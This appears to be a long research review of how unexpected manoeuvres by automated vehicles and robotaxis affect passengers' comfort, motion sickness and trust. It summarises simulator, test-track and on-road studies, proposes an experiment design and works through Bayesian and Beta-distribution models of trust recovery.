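Beggiato and colleagues suggest that a car could respond when a person's facial surprise rises by about 5 points, perhaps by giving information or driving more gently. On average, this threshold would pick out the people who watched and those who took over at the last moment. But individuals within each group varied widely, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If the scores were normally distributed, about 31% of those two groups would fall below the threshold, and about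 44% of the quick-check and planned take-over groups would exceed it.

Part of the rise also comes from comparing a highest score with an average, because the highest score will nearly always be larger. When the researchers compared the highest scores on both stretches, the rise shrank from 3.8 to 0.2 in the planned take-over group and from 4.8 to 2.9 in the quick-check group.

The study cannot show how well facial surprise indicates discomfort, because the researchers did not report moment-by-moment discomfort ratings to compare it with. The planned take-over group may have been quite uncomfortable but showed little surprise because they had seen the problem coming. The researchers sensibly suggest checking the face only after someone stops what they are doing and looks at the road, since the software might otherwise mistake surprise at something else, such as an email, for surprise at the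 car.

Average trust rose from 62% before the first drive to 75% after the fourth. Passengers did not rate their trust just before the late braking, so the ratings cannot show whether the braking reduced trust built up on the earlier drives.

### A design for one unexplained braking event

A better test would compare the same braking with and without a visible reason. The car could replay a recorded drive on a test track, as in Hungary, so that it always braked equally hard in the same place. Passengers would sit in the back, without controls, and listen to a podcast that left their eyes free. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

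- **Clear road:** the car brakes hard with nothing ahead.
- **Dummy:** the car brakes in exactly the same way as a child-sized dummy slides into the road.
- **Control:** the car passes the same spot at a steady speed, and no dummy appears.

Each passenger would take part only once, because a repeated event is no longer unexpected. For safety, everyone would have to know beforehand that the car might brake hard, which would probably make the braking a little less surprising.

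The key questions, each rated from 1 to 7, would be "How unexpected was what the car did?" and "How unexpected was what happened on the road?" The clear-road group should score high on the question about the car and low on the one about the road, and the dummy group should do the reverse. Passengers who missed the dummy would also find the braking unexplained, so eye tracking would be used to identify them. The main analysis should still include them, to keep the benefit of random assignment.

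| Time | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes before braking | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Starting level |
| Last 30 seconds before braking | Gaze, skin conductance and heart rate | Personal baseline, and whether the passenger was watching the road |
| First second after braking begins | Blinks and head movement | Startle and the physical jolt |
| 1 to 10 seconds after | Gaze, skin conductance and heart rate | Arousal, and whether the passenger looks for a cause |
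| 30 seconds after | Trust, then the two questions about unexpectedness | Immediate effect, with trust first so that the other questions cannot influence it |
| End of the ride | Trust, then a short interview | What the passenger thinks happened |
| One week later | Trust, and the offer of another ride | Whether any loss lasts and affects behaviour |

The control group would answer the same questions at the same points on the route. Everyone would also answer them once on a quiet stretch early in the ride, so that passengers would not take the questions as a sign that something odd had happened.

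The researchers would need about 36 people per group, or 108 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one point between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Suppose average trust starts at 5.5 in every group. Thirty seconds after the braking, it is 4.3 in the clear-road group, 5.3 in the dummy group and 5.6 in the control group. Braking without a visible reason therefore lowered trust by one point more than the same braking with a visible reason. If skin conductance rose equally in both braking groups, it reflected the jolt or general excitement but not the loss of trust. If trust in the clear-road group is back at 5.4 a week later and most of its members accept another ride, the loss was real but short-lived.

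## How does surprise affect comfort and motion sickness?

An unexpected manoeuvre can make passengers physically uncomfortable, because they are not braced for it, or uneasy, because they wonder whether the car is safe. Either can happen alone, as when a speed bump jolts a passenger who is not worried, or a passenger worries throughout a smooth ride. In laboratory experiments, people also get sicker from motion they cannot predict than from the same motion when they can predict it.

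### When the body is not ready

Östh and colleagues found that people's heads move less when they brake a car themselves than when the car brakes on its own. Drivers lean into a curve, while passengers tilt outwards, according to research cited in *On the road to comfort* (2024), a simulator study of motion sickness.

Passengers who deliberately tilt their heads into the curve feel less sick, but it also matters whether they make the movement themselves. In another experiment, people moved back and forth while their heads tilted either in line with the forces on them or against them. Tilting in line made them less sick when they did it themselves, but more sick when the apparatus did it for them. This may be because people can predict what they will feel when they move their own heads.

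According to sensory conflict theory, one of the most widely accepted explanations of motion sickness, people feel sick when the motion they sense differs from the motion their brain expected. This may be why passengers get carsick far more often than drivers.

### The same motion, predictable or not

Kuiper, Bos and colleagues (*Knowing What's Coming*, 2019) tested whether predictability matters when the motion stays the same. Seventeen people sat in a closed cabin on a 40-metre track. They could not see out, and white noise in their headphones masked the motors. The cabin repeated the same 8-second movement, about 9 metres out and back, for 15 minutes on each of three days.

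| Ride | Pause between movements | Direction | Average sickness at the end (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Always 8 seconds | Always forwards, then back | 2.36 |
| Unpredictable direction | Always 8 seconds | Forwards first or backwards first, in irregular order | 3.58 |
| Unpredictable timing | 4 to 12 seconds | Always forwards, then back | 3.58 |

Sickness was 52% higher on both unpredictable rides than on the predictable one. Most people felt only mildly unwell. On the rating scale, scores from 2 to 5 stand for symptoms such as dizziness or sweating, and nausea begins at 6. The international standard for estimating motion sickness takes only physical motion into account, and its formula predicted almost the same rate of vomiting for all three rides, about 7.5%.

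When only the direction of motion varied in Kuiper and colleagues' study, people knew when the cabin would move, yet they felt as sick as when the timing varied. The researchers conclude that sickness comes from a mismatch between expected and sensed motion rather than from a lack of preparation. This doesn't quite follow, because people also need to know the direction to brace properly, and tensing the neck for a push forwards prepares it badly for a push backwards.

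The participants also knew that one ride would be highly repetitive and the others would vary, and people who expect to feel ill are more likely to feel ill. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, one of the main analyses included only 14 of the 17 participants. Still, the result agrees with an earlier experiment by Rolnick and Lubow, which Kuiper and colleagues cite. In that experiment, people who controlled the motion felt less sick than people who underwent the same motion passively, a difference of about 35%.

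The people in the cabin may have experienced no automation surprise, because they all knew the next movement was coming and had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. Symptoms in the experiment built up over many minutes, so one hard stop is unlikely to make a robotaxi passenger sick. A long series of small turns and stops could, even if the passenger found none of them surprising. The number of surprises would therefore be a poor predictor of who gets sick.

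### Do warnings help in a real car?

If predicting movement helps prevent motion sickness, a warning just before each movement should help. In another paper, *Knowing what's coming*, Kuiper, Bos and colleagues moved 20 people back and forth on the track while playing sounds that either announced the timing and direction of each movement or gave no useful information. The informative sounds reduced sickness.

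Warning vibrations have given mixed results. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* describes a ride with short forward bursts at irregular intervals, rather like driving in a traffic jam. Vibrations before each burst did not clearly reduce motion sickness. The direction never changed, so the vibrations could signal only the timing of each burst.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because a later experiment varied both timing and direction and still found no significant benefit. Reuten, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Motion Sickness by Anticipatory Cues*, gave 24 people a spoken "forward" or "backward", or a vibration running along their thighs, one second before each movement. In comparison sessions, the same people received the signals during the movement, when they were useless. The researchers found an effect only when they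 pooled results in a further analysis, and it was small.

The same research group found a larger benefit in a real car. In *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road* (2024), passengers rode around a test track while the car changed lanes, sped up and slowed down. Vibrations before the manoeuvres reduced symptoms of car sickness by 40%, and sounds were less effective. This is the most relevant result for robotaxis, although a test track has no traffic to force unplanned manoeuvres. The most alarming manoeuvres may be the hardest to announce, because a car can signal a planned lane change but probably cannot give a useful warning before braking for a child who has just run out.

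Driving in a more regular pattern might also make the motion predictable, but only if passengers notice it. In *On the road to comfort*, 20 students sat through two half-hour simulated drives with 60 bends each and no view of the road. On one drive, three right turns always followed three left turns; on the other, the order was irregular. The students felt about equally sick on both drives, and none noticed the pattern. They might have noticed a simpler one, but real streets are far less regular than either drive.

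The benefit of predicting motion is also hard to separate from the benefit of seeing it. *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings using anticipatory cues* reports that 90% of people who saw visual cues about the coming motion lasted an hour of wave-like motion without persistent moderate nausea, compared with 33% of the control group. But 78% of people whose visual cues did not show what was coming also lasted the hour, and the difference between the two cue groups was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the motion as it happened.

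### Uneasy on a smooth ride

In a simulator study by van Elburg and colleagues, a pedestrian ahead made dynamic driving less comfortable even though the car moved in the same way. This is the clearest evidence that worry alone can reduce comfort. Knowing the reason for a manoeuvre can have the opposite effect. Carlowitz and colleagues found that passengers accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly.

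Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, asked nine experts to list words for comfortable and uncomfortable rides in automated vehicles and in ordinary taxis, buses and trains. The researchers sorted the words for automated vehicles into seven kinds of comfort and ten kinds of discomfort. The discomforts included lack of control, unfulfilled expectations and poor communication, and an unexplained stop could cause all three at once.

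One expert said that an unexpected event makes passengers uncomfortable, especially when the car does not explain it, and that a car that acts as expected may not need to explain anything. Two others described comfort as a weak feeling that people may not notice and discomfort as an intense one. Another thought that when a ride disappoints passengers, they notice everything uncomfortable about it. If so, a single odd manoeuvre might also draw their attention to a hard seat or noise.

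The experts also mentioned embarrassment. A passenger in a car stuck behind an obstacle may feel judged by the drivers going round it, even though nothing is physically wrong.

Physical discomfort can also lead to worry. Peng and colleagues suggest that a jerky ride may make passengers stop what they are doing and watch the car, which could make them even more uncomfortable. A passenger absorbed in a film might avoid this.

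These are informed opinions from a two-hour online meeting in 2021, and all nine experts became co-authors of the paper. The workshop helps identify what might make passengers uncomfortable, but it did not measure how often any of these things do. The paper also quotes Hartwich and colleagues, who describe discomfort as tension "originating from unexpected, unpredictable or unclear actions of the automated system", which makes surprise a cause of discomfort by definition.

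### What older passengers said in Delft

In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a 20-minute ride around the Dutch city of Delft. The passengers believed the vehicle was automated, but a person was driving it from behind wooden shields. The shields also covered the side windows, so passengers watched the road on three screens. The route included city streets with cyclists and a stretch of motorway. The drivers had instructions to brake gently, avoid abrupt manoeuvres and keep well away from other road users.

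Most passengers enjoyed the ride, and 23 of the 27 described feelings such as being relaxed, safe or at ease. Nine described both comfort and discomfort. One felt a little dizzy from the screens and thought the vehicle had detected the speed bumps too late, but still called the ride quite comfortable. Many also complained of the heat, because it was summer and the vehicle had no air conditioning.

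Other passengers were uneasy despite the gentle driving. One said, "My comfort is less because I have to pay attention." Another kept thinking about Tesla accidents and what would happen in a crash. Some said they had trusted the vehicle only because they had no choice, since they could not step in. But one passenger said they would be more alert but not necessarily less comfortable while watching the road.

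The vehicle also did some unexpected things. It gave way to pedestrians who did not have priority, which confused some passengers. It was sometimes slow to react to traffic lights, which reminded people of a distracted driver. One passenger said they would have braked earlier once or twice. Late braking may cause both kinds of discomfort, because the braking is harder and because passengers wonder beforehand whether the vehicle has detected the danger.

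The passengers knew that a "safety driver" was sitting behind the shield, and ten of them talked about the driver's role. One said they would have been less comfortable without knowing he was there. Passengers in a robotaxi with no safety driver don't have this reassurance, so the same ride might feel worse to them.

The ride contained no staged surprises, and the researchers had asked everyone to pay attention to their comfort, which may have made small annoyances more noticeable. The interviews therefore show what can make a calm ride uncomfortable, but provide little evidence of how older people would react to a hard stop.

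### A year later

Some passengers in Delft felt uncomfortable at first because everything was new, and relaxed as the ride went on. However, *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that discomfort will disappear once people are used to driverless cars.

Researchers invited 28 people, aged 20 to 72, to a driving simulator twice, a year apart. The simulator did not move, so any discomfort came from what people saw and thought rather than from forces on the body. The pedals and steering wheel did not work, and participants used a lever to report their discomfort.

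Each visit included a city drive and a drive in which the car approached a slower truck three times. The city drive was the same both times and included 11 potentially uncomfortable events, such as roadworks, red lights and a car cutting in. On the truck drive, the car came within 9.2 metres of the truck in the first year and 2.7 metres in the second, and discomfort rose accordingly.

The researchers averaged each person's discomfort over each whole drive and compared how people ranked from one drive to another. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation across the year was 0.82 for the two truck drives and 0.71 for the two city drives. Across all pairs of drives, correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. These figures are imprecise because the study had only 28 people, and the true value for the lowest correlation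 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The same people tended to be uncomfortable in both years, but this doesn't show that each person was uncomfortable in the same places. Someone who disliked the roadworks in the first year and the red lights in the second could have had the same average discomfort in both. The group's average discomfort curves, however, looked very similar in the two years, with the highest discomfort at the roadworks on the faster city road, followed by the red lights.

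A general tendency to feel uncomfortable may have persisted, because people who disliked the truck drive also tended to dislike the city drive on the same day (correlations of 0.78 in the first year and 0.70 in the second). A habit of using the lever in a certain way may also have persisted. Seven people never pressed it on the first city drive, and four of them did not press it on the second either. These four may have felt fine both times, or they may not report mild discomfort.

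The researchers also looked for personal characteristics that went with discomfort. Negative numbers in the table mean less discomfort.

| Characteristic | Who reported less discomfort | Correlation, across the four drives |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automated vehicles beforehand | People with more trust | −0.24 to −0.53 |
| Gender | Men | −0.25 to −0.41 |
| Age | Older people | −0.22 to −0.35 |
| Interest in technology | People with more interest | −0.12 to −0.31 |
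| Own driving style | More assertive drivers | −0.03 to −0.28 |
| Willingness to use an automated vehicle | More willing people | −0.02 to −0.25 |
| Distance driven per year | No clear pattern | −0.09 to 0.09 |

Only three of these 28 correlations were statistically significant, two for trust and one for gender, and chance alone would produce one or two. The characteristics were also related to each other. Older people, for example, started with more trust, which may explain why they reported less discomfort. Either way, the results do not support the common assumption that older passengers will be the most uneasy.

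### Will familiarity make people comfortable?

Passengers' discomfort can improve overall even when their scores correlate highly across the year. Suppose three passengers score 10, 30 and 60 for discomfort in the first year and 5, 15 and 30 in the second. Each passenger's discomfort has halved, but their ranks are the same, so the correlation is 1.

The average curves for the city drives are better evidence, and they barely changed. One visit in which the car handled everything safely did not make people noticeably more comfortable a year later. But one visit is a weak test of familiarity, since someone who takes a robotaxi to work every day would have hundreds of rides in a year. Beggiato and colleagues acknowledge that such repeated experience could make people more comfortable.

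They also expect some discomfort to remain where passengers cannot tell whether the car has detected something. A passenger approaching a red light does not know that the car has detected it until the car slows down, however many times it has stopped before. Familiarity would probably help more with the strangeness of an empty driver's seat. It might make everyone somewhat more comfortable but still leave the most anxious passengers less comfortable than the rest.

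### Does trust make people comfortable?

In July 2018, 55 people rode in a four-seat driverless shuttle on a disused airfield in England for Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold's study, *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*. Strangers rode in pairs, with a safety steward and a researcher on board. Each pair rode four times, at a top speed of 8 or 16 km/h, and swapped between forward-facing and backward-facing seats.

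People who trusted automated vehicles more also expected the ride to be more comfortable, with a correlation of 0.61. After the ride, the correlation between trust and reported comfort was 0.62. Both ratings rose, trust from 6.8 to 7.8 out of 10 and comfort from 6.6 to 7.5. The researchers interpret trust as an important predictor of comfort.

Trust may well make passengers comfortable, because they have less to worry about. A comfortable ride may also make them trust the vehicle, by suggesting that it is well made. Enthusiasm for the technology could raise both ratings, and people who were more interested in automated vehicles did trust them more. Trust and comfort were already almost as strongly correlated before anyone had ridden, so the comfort of the ride cannot have created the correlation.

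Ratings from the rides suggest that trust and comfort can change separately. Average trust was 8.7 when people faced forwards at the lower speed and 6.7 when they faced backwards at the higher speed. Comfort stayed between about 6.4 and 6.6. However, the comfort ratings covered seating, noise, acceleration, vibration, temperature and personal space, so they could easily have missed unease about going backwards.

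To find out whether trust affects comfort, researchers would have to change trust without changing the ride. They could tell half the passengers more about the vehicle's safety record, then drive everyone along the same route in the same way. To test whether comfort affects trust, they could make the cabin too hot for half the passengers and see whether those people trusted the driving less.

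## How much trust does a surprise cost, and does it come back?

A surprise can reduce a passenger's trust in the vehicle considerably or not at all. In experiments with staged malfunctions, trust ratings usually dropped and then recovered, often within a few uneventful drives. In one study, a sudden stop for a visible pedestrian did not measurably reduce trust. But these experiments ended on the day of the surprise, so they don't show whether people would have booked another ride a week later.

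### What one hard stop suggests about the car

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 5% chance that the vehicle is faulty. The car then brakes hard on an apparently empty road. The passenger believes that on a stretch like this one, a faulty car would do so with a probability of 0.10 and a sound car with a probability of 0.005. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the new probability of a fault:

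P(fault | braking) = (0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.51

In this illustrative example, one stop raises the passenger's suspicion from 5% to about 51%. Nobody has measured these numbers in passengers.

The passenger's belief in a fault rises so much because a faulty car is 20 times as likely as a sound one to brake like this. If a pedestrian had stepped into the road, a faulty car and a sound one might each have braked with a probability of 0.9, so the passenger's belief in a fault would stay at 5%, however hard the stop.

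A stop can even be evidence that the car is sound. If a sound car would brake for the pedestrian 99% of the time and a faulty one only 80%, the passenger's suspicion of a fault should fall slightly, to about 4%.

How strongly people suspect a fault after a surprise also depends on how strongly they suspected one before it. After the same stop on the empty road, someone who started at 1% should reach 17%, and someone who started at 20% should reach 83%.

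Smooth driving reduces suspicion much more slowly than a hard stop raises it. On each similar stretch, the probability of not braking hard is 0.90 for a faulty car and 0.995 for a sound one. An uneventful stretch is therefore only weak evidence that the car is sound, and about 30 are needed to lower suspicion from 51% to 5%. A passenger who stays suspicious of a car for several rides after one bad stop may be reasoning quite well.

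A passenger's trust depends only partly on how likely they think a fault is. Someone who thinks the car probably brakes too often may still ride in it, but most people would get out if they thought there was a 5% chance of a fault that could kill someone.

### Keeping score over many rides

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe how trust changes over many interactions. They started from three earlier findings: trust now depends heavily on trust a moment ago, bad experiences usually weigh more than good ones, and trust settles down with repeated use. Their model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. One number grows with each success and the other with each failure. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

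trust = good ÷ (good + bad)

For example, a passenger with 20 units of good experience and 5 of bad has a trust of 20 ÷ 25, or 0.80. A surprise with a weight of 5 raises the bad total to 10, and trust falls to 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If each smooth segment of a ride has a weight of 1, 20 of them raise the good total to 40, and trust returns to 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80.

The number of smooth segments needed to restore trust after one surprise is the earlier ratio of good to bad experience, multiplied by the weight of a surprise relative to a smooth segment. Here that is 4 × 5, or 20. A passenger whose trust had been 0.90 would need 9 × 5, or 45, because their trust has to return to a higher level.

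Experience makes trust steadier in this model. The same surprise would lower trust from 0.80 to 0.40 for a newcomer with 4 units of good experience and 1 of bad, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for a regular rider with 200 and 50. For trust, at least, this goes against Carsten and Martens's prediction that surprises will have a stronger effect as they become rarer. The regular rider may well be more surprised, but has more good experience to set against the event.

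Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector helped them but made mistakes, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The model used a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest. Its typical error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most people, a failure did affect trust more than a success.

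Some people did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because they reported very little trust whatever the drones did. A passenger like the disbelievers would probably still have little trust in the vehicle after many smooth rides.

The model would need changes before it suited a robotaxi. It assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, but a software update can change a car's driving overnight. It also assumes that people know at once whether the machine has succeeded or failed. A passenger whose car has stopped at a green light may not find out for a minute, or ever, whether it was right to stop. The people in the drone study were also in no physical danger, since they were sitting at a screen.

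### An early failure and a late one

*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that are a good test of the model. Passengers sat alone in a small Level 4 pod with a usual top speed of about 10 km/h. They took nine rides of about four minutes and filled in a trust questionnaire after each one. On one ride, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 cm away, and lost all power five seconds later. The wall was a fabric sheet and the pod was following a programmed route, but the passengers did not know that the failure was staged.

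For 25 people, the failure happened on the fifth ride. Their trust dropped sharply but recovered on the next ride, and by the seventh ride it was higher than before the failure. For another 25 people, the failure happened on the first ride. Their trust dropped by about the same amount but took around seven rides to return to its starting level. After nine rides, the two groups trusted the pod equally.

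The Beta model correctly predicts the final level of trust, but not how trust changed along the way. Because the order of events does not affect the model's totals, it predicts that two similar groups with eight good rides and one bad one will end up with equal trust, as these did. But it also predicts a deeper drop after an early failure and a slower recovery for people who had built up more trust. In the pod, the drops were about equal, and the people who had already taken four good rides recovered faster.

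Proctor suggests that these people may have seen the failure as a momentary glitch. In the Bayes example, this would add a third possibility to "faulty" and "sound", which is that a good vehicle had failed briefly. People whose first ride ended at a wall had no good rides to support that explanation. But the two groups took part in separate trials, and Proctor warns against generalising from such small samples.

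Another of these trials helps clarify what should count as one smooth segment in the Beta model. Twenty people took eight four-minute rides and another 20 took four eight-minute rides, all without a failure. Trust was consistently higher in the group that took the short rides, although both groups spent 32 minutes in the pod. Completing a ride may therefore build more trust than the same number of minutes in the middle of one. The people on short rides also had more breaks and answered the questionnaire more often, which may have affected their ratings.

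### Malfunctions on a simulated motorway

In *The More You Know* (2019), Kraus, Scholz and colleagues reported a similar dip and recovery in trust in two simulator studies of a Level 3 car. The car overtook other vehicles by itself while participants played a game on a tablet. Halfway through, some of them experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the motorway. The researchers paused the simulation after each overtaking manoeuvre or malfunction and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

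| Group | Before | Just after the malfunction | After the next overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First study, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second study, malfunction, no reason given beforehand | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second study, malfunction, reason given beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and one normal manoeuvre restored nearly all of that loss. By the end of the drive, trust was no lower in the groups that had experienced an unexplained malfunction than in the comparison groups. The samples were too small to be sure of this, with 31 participants in the first study and 47, split into four groups, in the second.

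One group of 12 people in the second study hardly lost any trust. The researchers had told them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and had let them experience such a stop during practice. Participants in the first study had also practised with a malfunction, but without learning the reason for it, and their trust still dropped. Knowing the reason may therefore have helped more than the practice, although this compares people from two different studies.

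Trust did not always recover. In the first study, the car also asked participants to take over twice because it had reached the limits of what it could handle. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. After the second, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 in the group without a malfunction, and was 5.02 after the car resumed driving. The study ended there, so trust may have fallen lastingly or may have needed longer to recover. Robotaxi passengers don't receive such requests, but they might react similarly to a car that repeatedly stops to wait for help.

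### Late braking, again and again

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tested the failure most like an ordinary robotaxi surprise in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*. They showed people online recordings of a simulated Level 2 car driving through ten junctions. The car normally began braking smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line, but at some junctions it braked hard from less than 25 metres away. Viewers rated their trust after each junction and could press a key if they wanted to take over.

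Trust fell considerably the first time the car braked late, and less the second time. Trust recovered between the two events, but more slowly than it had grown at the start. Liu and colleagues attribute this to viewers having learned that the car was not perfect. That lesson may be useful, since a passenger who has seen a car brake late has good reason to think it might do so again.

The researchers identified two broad groups among 138 people. "Confident" people started with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more of it during the recovery. "Skeptical" people started with less trust and lost more. An average trust curve can therefore hide two quite different reactions to the same braking. However, the participants only watched the car brake, and it was a car that a driver is supposed to supervise.

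### A sudden stop that cost no measurable trust

The most reassuring evidence comes from older people. Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, gave 37 people, nearly all over 60, six journeys in a pod on a university campus. The passengers believed the pod drove itself, but an operator walked behind it with a remote control. On one journey, the pod made a planned stop. On another, it stopped suddenly when a researcher answered a mobile phone and walked in front of it. The screen showed a message that the pod had detected a hazard and would soon continue.

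Average trust was 7.11 out of 10 before the first journey, 9.16 after the journey with the sudden stop, and 9.00 after the one with the planned stop. Trust rose as people gained experience with the pod, and the surprise made no significant difference.

Passengers did react physically to the sudden stop. Among the 30 people with usable recordings, skin conductance was higher in the 30 seconds after the sudden stop than in the 30 seconds before it, but showed no such rise after the planned stop. Heart rate did not change significantly. Passengers also looked more at the road ahead and less at the screen during the sudden stop.

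The researchers asked about trust only after each journey had ended safely. They acknowledge that trust may have dipped when the pod stopped, then recovered before they asked. Passengers also gave their ratings aloud to a researcher, which may have encouraged politeness. Nobody pressed the stop button on the screen, but 12 of the 37 passengers later expressed some unease about the stop, and one had been nervous that the pod would not stop at all.

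The study is weak evidence about automation surprise, because the pod did what almost anyone would have wanted. It also moved at walking pace, with a safety person on board and marshals around it. By Bayes' rule, a stop like this should hardly reduce trust, and may increase it by showing that the pod can detect people. One passenger seems to have reasoned this way, saying after the ride that the pod "had stopped before, would this time".

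### Doubts on an easy road

*When Three Share the Ride* (Morkute and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trusted an automated car more in an emergency than on a calm drive, which suggests that trust does not depend mainly on danger. Thirty-six young adults, in groups of three, took four ten-minute drives in virtual reality. The car drove itself in two of the drives, and a member of the group drove in the other two. Each kind of drive had a calm version, in which the car left a motorway normally, and an urgent version, with a roadblock and an overturned car. Participants held down a button whenever they lost trust and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each drive.

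| Drive | Average trust rating | Time holding the button |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, calm | 3.71 | 5.6% |
| Automated, urgent | 4.10 | 2.5% |
| Human driver, calm | 4.54 | 1.6% |
| Human driver, urgent | 4.67 | 1.2% |

People held the button significantly longer on the calm automated drive than on any of the others. The questionnaires showed a similar pattern, but less clearly. When all four drives were compared, the only significant difference in the questionnaire scores was between the calm automated drive and the urgent one with a human driver.

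Passengers can see why a car swerves around a roadblock, but not why it stops on a clear road. On one automated drive, a passenger asked, "What's going on? Why did we stop?" Groups complained that the car did not use its indicators and seemed to be going round in circles. The researchers also suggest that people had more attention to spare on the calm drives and used it to question what the car was doing.

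The study doesn't show how much any single surprise reduced trust, because the researchers did not record the car's position and so could not match the button presses precisely to events. People had rated their trust at 3.77 before the drives, hardly different from 3.71 after the calm automated one. The calm automated drive may therefore have failed to build trust on average, and people may have lost trust only for moments at a time.

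Button times and questionnaire ratings agreed moderately well, with a correlation of −0.41 on the automated drives. This figure needs some caution because the reported degrees of freedom imply 120 pairs of measurements, but 36 people on two automated drives could produce only 72. Pressing the button was also partly a social decision, as people sometimes discussed whether to do it. Some who didn't press it sounded resigned to the car's behaviour rather than confident in it.

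### Ups and downs in a real robotaxi

Some robotaxi passengers in Guangzhou lost trust and regained it during a single ride. Wang and colleagues report that, in ratings taken every two minutes, trust fluctuated for 16 of the 30 first-time riders, rose for 11, stayed constant for two and declined for only one.

Twelve riders gave 26 reasons for a fall in trust, mostly mismatches between what they expected and what the car did. One said a lane change was incomprehensible and that the car needed more training. Another lost trust because the car did not slow down going downhill, a surprise caused by the absence of an expected action. A third thought the car had cut across the path of a bus at a junction, which seemed dangerous and not merely puzzling like the lane change.

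Twenty-one people gave 31 reasons for a rise in trust. They praised the car for keeping its distance, giving way to pedestrians and two-wheelers, and coping with complicated traffic. The same kind of event could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on how the car handled it. Responding smoothly to a motorcycle could reassure a passenger more than driving for several minutes on an empty road.

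Riders who had expected sudden manoeuvres said these did not affect their trust. One of them also felt more comfortable knowing that driverless cars operate only in restricted areas. If a passenger thinks robotaxis often move abruptly even when working properly, another abrupt move is little evidence of a fault.

These ratings come from a commercial service on public roads, which makes them more realistic than ratings from a pod or a simulator. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many points trust fell after each event. Asking about trust 20 or so times may also have prompted people to find reasons to change their ratings.

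### Why the results differ

| Study | Surprise | Cause or reason | Effect on trust | When people rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | Slow pod stops suddenly | Visible pedestrian and a message | No loss compared with a planned stop | After the journey |
| Kraus and colleagues, first study | Car stops beside the motorway | Warning, but no reason | Small drop, then recovery | Just after the event |
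| Proctor | Pod nearly hits a wall and loses power | None | Sharp drop, then recovery after one ride or about seven | After each ride |
| Liu and colleagues | Car brakes late at a junction | None for the lateness | Clear drop, then slow recovery | After each junction |
| Wang and colleagues | Various manoeuvres in traffic | Sometimes visible | Falls and rises within one ride | Every two minutes |

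A visible cause is the most plausible explanation for the high trust in the study of older people, but the event was also gentle, an explanation appeared on the screen, and the question about trust came late. Any of these could have kept the ratings high. The studies were not designed to be compared, and they differ in several ways at once.

Severity probably matters too. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, 38 people rode in a simulated car that could drive itself under some conditions. They experienced both a ransomware attack visible on a display and a silent failure of the turn signals. Trust fell more after the ransomware, perhaps because an attack is more frightening or because some people hardly noticed the missing signals. A passenger who doesn't notice a failure has no reason to trust the car less, even if the failure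 is dangerous.

The effect of a mistake on trust can also depend on the driving context, as Kaufman (2025) found for errors in what a car told its riders (*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*). For example, a passenger might be more likely to wonder what else the car has got wrong after a wrong message at a busy junction than after the same message on an empty street.

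High prior trust can soften the effect of a surprise or make it worse. In the Bayes example, a suspicious passenger ends up much more suspicious than a confident one, and the two groups in the online study fit that pattern. But someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect may be more disappointed by its first mistake. Four good rides probably protect trust better than high expectations do, because they give a passenger evidence that the car usually works.

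### Momentary doubt and lasting loss

Researchers can get different results depending on when they ask about trust. A passenger might lose trust for ten seconds during a hard stop, regain it when the car moves off, and truthfully report high trust at the end of the ride. *Trust in automated vehicles* separates situational trust, which concerns a single event, from learned trust, which builds up over many events. In these terms, the button in the virtual-reality study recorded situational trust, while a questionnaire after several rides comes closer to measuring learned trust.

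Brief losses of trust may still matter. A passenger who doubts the car for a few seconds at every junction might describe it as trustworthy and still find the journey tiring. But a brief loss after a malfunction may only mean that the passenger is sensibly waiting to see what the car does next.

There is little evidence on whether the loss of trust lasts. Proctor wanted to question people again several weeks later, or test them repeatedly over months, but could not do so in the commercial setting. Trust that recovers within two hours might fall again when someone tells a friend about the surprise or reads about a similar incident, or it might recover further as the memory fades.

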